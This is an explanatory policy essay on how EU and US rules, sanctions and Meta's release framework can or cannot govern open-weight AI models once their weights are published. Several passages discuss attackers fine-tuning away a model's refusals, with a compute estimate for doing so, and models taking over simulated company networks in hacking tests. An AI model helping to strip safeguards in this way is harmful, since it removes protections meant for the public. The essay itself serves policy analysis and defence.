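In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce made Anthropic cut off foreign users from two of its closed models. No government could make Meta do the same with Llama 3.1 405B, because copies are on computers Meta does not control. A rule about open-weight models has to take effect before the release or apply to parties other than the developer, such as the hosts that run the model and the businesses that buy access to it.

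The table lists the main kinds of rule and what each can still do in the two hardest cases, when the weights are already on thousands of computers and when the developer is in another country.

| Rule | Example | Once the weights are public | If the developer is abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | EU AI Act | Decides who has duties, but does not affect copies | Works if the developer reveals its computation |
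| Test before release | US voluntary framework | Too late to stop the release, though results can warn defenders | Needs cooperation or early access through an API |
| Duties on developers | EU risk assessments | Can force a corrected version and remove the official download | Works on companies that want to do business in the EU |
| Limits on hosts and buyers | Proposed US measures against Chinese models | Work on businesses, but hardly on private copies | Work, because the hosts and buyers are at home |
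| Company policy | Meta's framework | Nothing | Binds only the company that wrote it |

### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Computation is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it in advance, whereas finding out what a model can do requires testing it.

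| Model | Training operations | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | About 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% |

Llama 3.1 405B is far above the threshold, but DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months later and scored higher on Epoch AI's index, is well below it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users. The provider of a model above the threshold can try to show that it does not carry such risk.

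The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is harder to apply to mixture-of-experts models, because their training computation depends on their active parameters, the ones used for each token. Kimi K3 has about 104 billion active parameters, so its pretraining would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on roughly that many tokens, and Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold. Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active parameters, would need about 40 trillion tokens. Post-training counts too, and neither company has published its model's total training computation. The European Commission therefore depends on providers, who must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

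Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Once the developer has published the weights, protecting them from theft is pointless, and reducing risks is harder because the provider can't rely on filters or account bans. Meta has until August 2027, three years after it released Llama 3.1 405B, to make the model comply, because the Act gives extra time for models released before August 2025.

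### Where the open-source exemption stops

Developers of open-source models have fewer duties under the Act. They do not have to write the technical documentation that other providers prepare for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. Open-source developers must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Mistral did not publish such a summary with Mistral 7B.

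Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption ends when a model carries systemic risk. A frontier model therefore gets no relief for being open. The law firm Steptoe explains that the Commission's guidelines also require an open-source licence, and that they reject licences that forbid commercial use, limit the number of users or demand a separate agreement for certain uses. Mistral 7B's Apache licence qualifies, but Llama 3.1's does not because it sets a limit of 700 million users. Llama 3.1 405B would therefore not have been exempt even if Meta had trained it with a tenth of the computation.

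In October 2026, Kitson linked Meta's open releases to this exemption in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The link is plausible for the small Muse Glimmer, which has an Apache licence. Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify, because large hosts need a separate agreement with Meta.

Someone who changes a model can become a provider too. According to Steptoe, the guidelines suggest that this happens when the change takes more than a third as much computation as the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning all of its weights on 300 million tokens, the amount of text O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models, would take about 7 × 10²⁰, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. Small businesses that adapt a model for their own use therefore avoid a provider's duties, but so does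 almost anyone who trains away a model's refusals.

### Enforcement in the EU since August 2026

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that the Commission can now demand documents and access to a model for testing, and can order a provider to reduce a risk. It can fine a provider €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, and that these powers apply wherever the provider has its headquarters.

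The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies mainly sell closed models. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), though the AI Office can also commission outside evaluations.

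Most large developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Mistral among the signatories, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Suppose the EU's AI Office found next year that an open-weight model gave dangerous help with making weapons. If the model was Meta's, the office could make the company remove the files from its official pages, and large European hosts would probably remove them too. Companies that had already downloaded the model would still have working copies. If the developer was a Chinese company with no office or customers in Europe, the Commission might have trouble even collecting a fine. The Commission's strongest threat is to shut a developer out of the EU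 market, which matters most to companies that earn money there.

Another new EU rule applies to products instead of models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Image models have caused some of the best-documented harm from open weights. The ban can still have some effect after a model's weights are released, because regulators can act against the apps and websites that make such images easy to produce. It will do little to stop people who run a model at home, against whom the police have to rely on ordinary criminal law.

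### The United States before 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report safety tests of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with less than two fifths of the US threshold. The order set no policy on widely available weights. Biden acknowledged in it that publishing weights helps innovation but also lets people remove safeguards, and he gave the Commerce Department 270 days to study the question and recommend a policy.

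The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency within that department, published its answer on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, watch for signs of danger and be ready to act on them.

This was sensible advice for models of that generation, since Meta's own studies had found no significant benefit to attackers. But monitoring cannot affect models already released, so it works only if officials spot a danger in closed models and act before open ones catch up.

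Some legislators wanted to go further. TIME reported in 2024 that two bills, SB 1047 in California and the ENFORCE Act in Congress, would have limited what companies like Meta could publish. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. The final version limited this requirement to copies the developer controlled, because developers cannot shut down other copies. California's governor vetoed the bill, and Congress did not pass the ENFORCE Act.

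President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI plan that July encouraged open-weight models. California passed a milder law, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information about their safety measures and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The threshold may be too high to cover the largest open models. Unless its post-training used an enormous amount of computation, Muse Spark Open would reach the threshold only if it was pretrained on about 400 trillion tokens, 26 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

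### Testing before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on the most serious risks from AI. It set up a voluntary arrangement for developers of certain frontier models to give the government early access, so that officials can test the models' hacking abilities before wider release.

The White House met large technology companies on 4 August to go over the details of its plan to vet AI models. The next day, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the policy would not apply to open-weight models, citing three people familiar with it. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described this as an exemption for American companies' open models and wrote that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

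About a week later, the administration was reportedly preparing to change its position. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the framework could include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. As long as the framework is secret, outsiders can't check whether the government made this change.

The exemption reversed the right priorities, because testing before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw. It was easier to defend in August, when the best open models were clearly behind in government hacking tests, although a model can be dangerous without being the best in the world.

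The reported change has the same problem. If "frontier-level" means as capable as the best current closed models, an open model that always trails them by several months will never need testing, however capable it becomes. A fixed standard would work better. For example, the government could test every open model that might match the hacking skill of Claude Mythos 5, even after closed models have far surpassed it.

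A voluntary American framework has no power over Moonshot or Zhipu. CAISI and its British counterpart were still able to test Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, because Moonshot first offered the model as a service. Hospitals and software companies can learn from such tests what to prepare for, but neither institute had the power to delay the release.

Several bills on frontier AI are before Congress, but none had become law by early December 2026. For open weights, a crucial detail in any such bill is whether the government has to decide on a model's release before publication, because a power to suspend the model afterwards would work on the developer's own service and on American hosts, but not on downloaded copies.

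The White House has given few other signs of its intentions. In August it published a national security strategy for science and technology that names 15 critical areas. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the 24-page document never mentions open weights. The White House science office, which wrote the strategy, still had to produce a separate plan for AI.

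### Bans, sanctions and disclosure for Chinese models

On 20 July 2026, days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Uko (2026) reported that Trump administration officials were reviving a push to ban Chinese AI models on cybersecurity grounds. According to the article, a ban could be nearly impossible to enforce because the weights can be downloaded.

How well a ban worked would depend on whose behaviour the government wanted to change. Large companies and American hosts would obey, which would affect most users of the biggest models, because few people have the machines to run them. Even at 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, about as much as 18 H100 chips have. Small Qwen models fit on a laptop, and a ban could hardly stop people from using them at home. Criminals would have the least reason to comply, and foreign ones could rent banned models from hosts outside the United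 States. A ban could therefore reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese developers, but it would do little to prevent misuse.

Officials would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. Developers, some of them American, have built thousands of models on Qwen, and a fine-tuned copy can carry a different name. Opponents could challenge a broad ban in court. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the Constitution protects software source code as speech. Opponents could argue that it protects published weights too, although people don't write weights as they write source code.

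In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions instead, saying the administration could impose them on Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property by distilling American models. The effect on companies that host the models would depend partly on each model's licence. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot, and sanctions could forbid American companies from signing one. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which requires no such agreement, so hosts might be able to keep offering it.

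By November the administration was considering something much milder. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report of 18 November, describes a plan to make American companies disclose on their websites when they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials hoped to discourage such use without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support within the administration or would become a formal rule.

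A disclosure rule would still work after a model's release, because it applies to businesses that the government can find. But it would tell customers little about their risk. Airbnb replied that it used only a limited number of Chinese models and ran them through American providers, which kept its data separate, but a company that sent its customers' messages to a server in China might have to post the same notice. The rule would also do nothing about attackers, because they have no customers to inform.

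According to the same report, US officials had not yet restricted or punished any Chinese AI company. However, the website that published Kitson's article also reported in October that federal agencies may no longer use DeepSeek. Two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, are investigating American companies' use of Chinese models and have written to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor.

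China's government could do more than any American agency to stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model, but even it could act only on models that are not yet public.

### Meta's release thresholds

Companies make most release decisions themselves. The April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Meta first rates a model's risk without its safeguards. The rating is "high" if releasing the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that causes many deaths. Meta may release a model rated "high" only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

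For hacking, Meta begins with simple challenges, such as breaking into a single machine, and gives the model ten attempts at each. If a model has a chance p of solving a challenge in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

Meta sets the limit at 75%, which a model reaches when p is only about 13%. A model that stays below the limit in every category is rated moderate or lower. One that reaches it is provisionally rated "high", and Meta must run harder tests before releasing it. The rating becomes final if the model takes over at least one realistic company network in ten attempts without setting off an alarm, or if it produces a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software.

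By this standard, some Chinese open models may already be close to "high". GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes into working attacks on Firefox, although Meta's scenario is mainly about undiscovered flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro took over a simulated company network, but the test did not penalise it for setting off alarms.

Meta has stricter tests for models whose weights it might publish. It assumes attackers will train the model further, so it trains the model on a dangerous subject to estimate how capable it could become. OpenAI did much the same with gpt-oss. This is the right approach because it measures what people could do with the weights, not just how the model behaves at release.

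The framework is less convincing about safeguards. Its example of an acceptable result for biology is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a test of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks. Those thresholds mean little for an open model, because anyone can train it to stop refusing. If Meta applied its own assumption about attackers consistently, it could hardly ever publish the weights of a model it had rated high risk, but the framework does not forbid doing so outright.

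Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the April version "more rigorous", and it is in one respect, because more models should now count as high or critical risk. A model previously qualified mainly if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now it only has to "substantially contribute" to one. But Meta also changed the instruction for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so the result depends much more on how strictly Meta judges its own safeguards.

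Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk can approve a release. In August, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria and review whether releases met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). That could be a real check if the board reviews an open model before publication, because a review afterwards could improve only the next decision.

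### Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder

Meta has recently kept its newest model closed and published an older one. The first Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was closed. On 10 August Meta announced that it would publish the weights of version 1.2, alongside a long essay in which Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI (Fortune, 2026). By 2 September Meta had released version 1.3 but had not decided whether to publish its weights. Version 1.2 became Muse Spark Open on 15 October. By then Meta had also launched the more advanced Muse Wonder, which it kept closed.

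Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that Meta generally does not publish its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. This is in tension with Zuckerberg's remark on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret. Kitson reported that Meta had published no performance data for Muse Wonder. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much capability Meta held back, or whether Muse Wonder crossed one of Meta's safety thresholds or was simply the model Meta most wanted to sell.

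Meta judged Muse Spark Open under a newer set of rules, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and announced that the model met the thresholds for release. It published detailed results in the model card that day and said the full evaluation report would follow "soon". Outside experts could therefore start checking the evidence only after the weights were public, though Meta could easily have published the evidence first.

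Publishing an older model is still a sensible precaution because it gives a company time to see how people misuse the model on its own service, and to learn from the newer model which dangers are coming. But one company's caution has a limited effect when others publish equally capable models. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, Kimi K3 was already available, and Lambert ranked it higher. Twenty days after Meta's release, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
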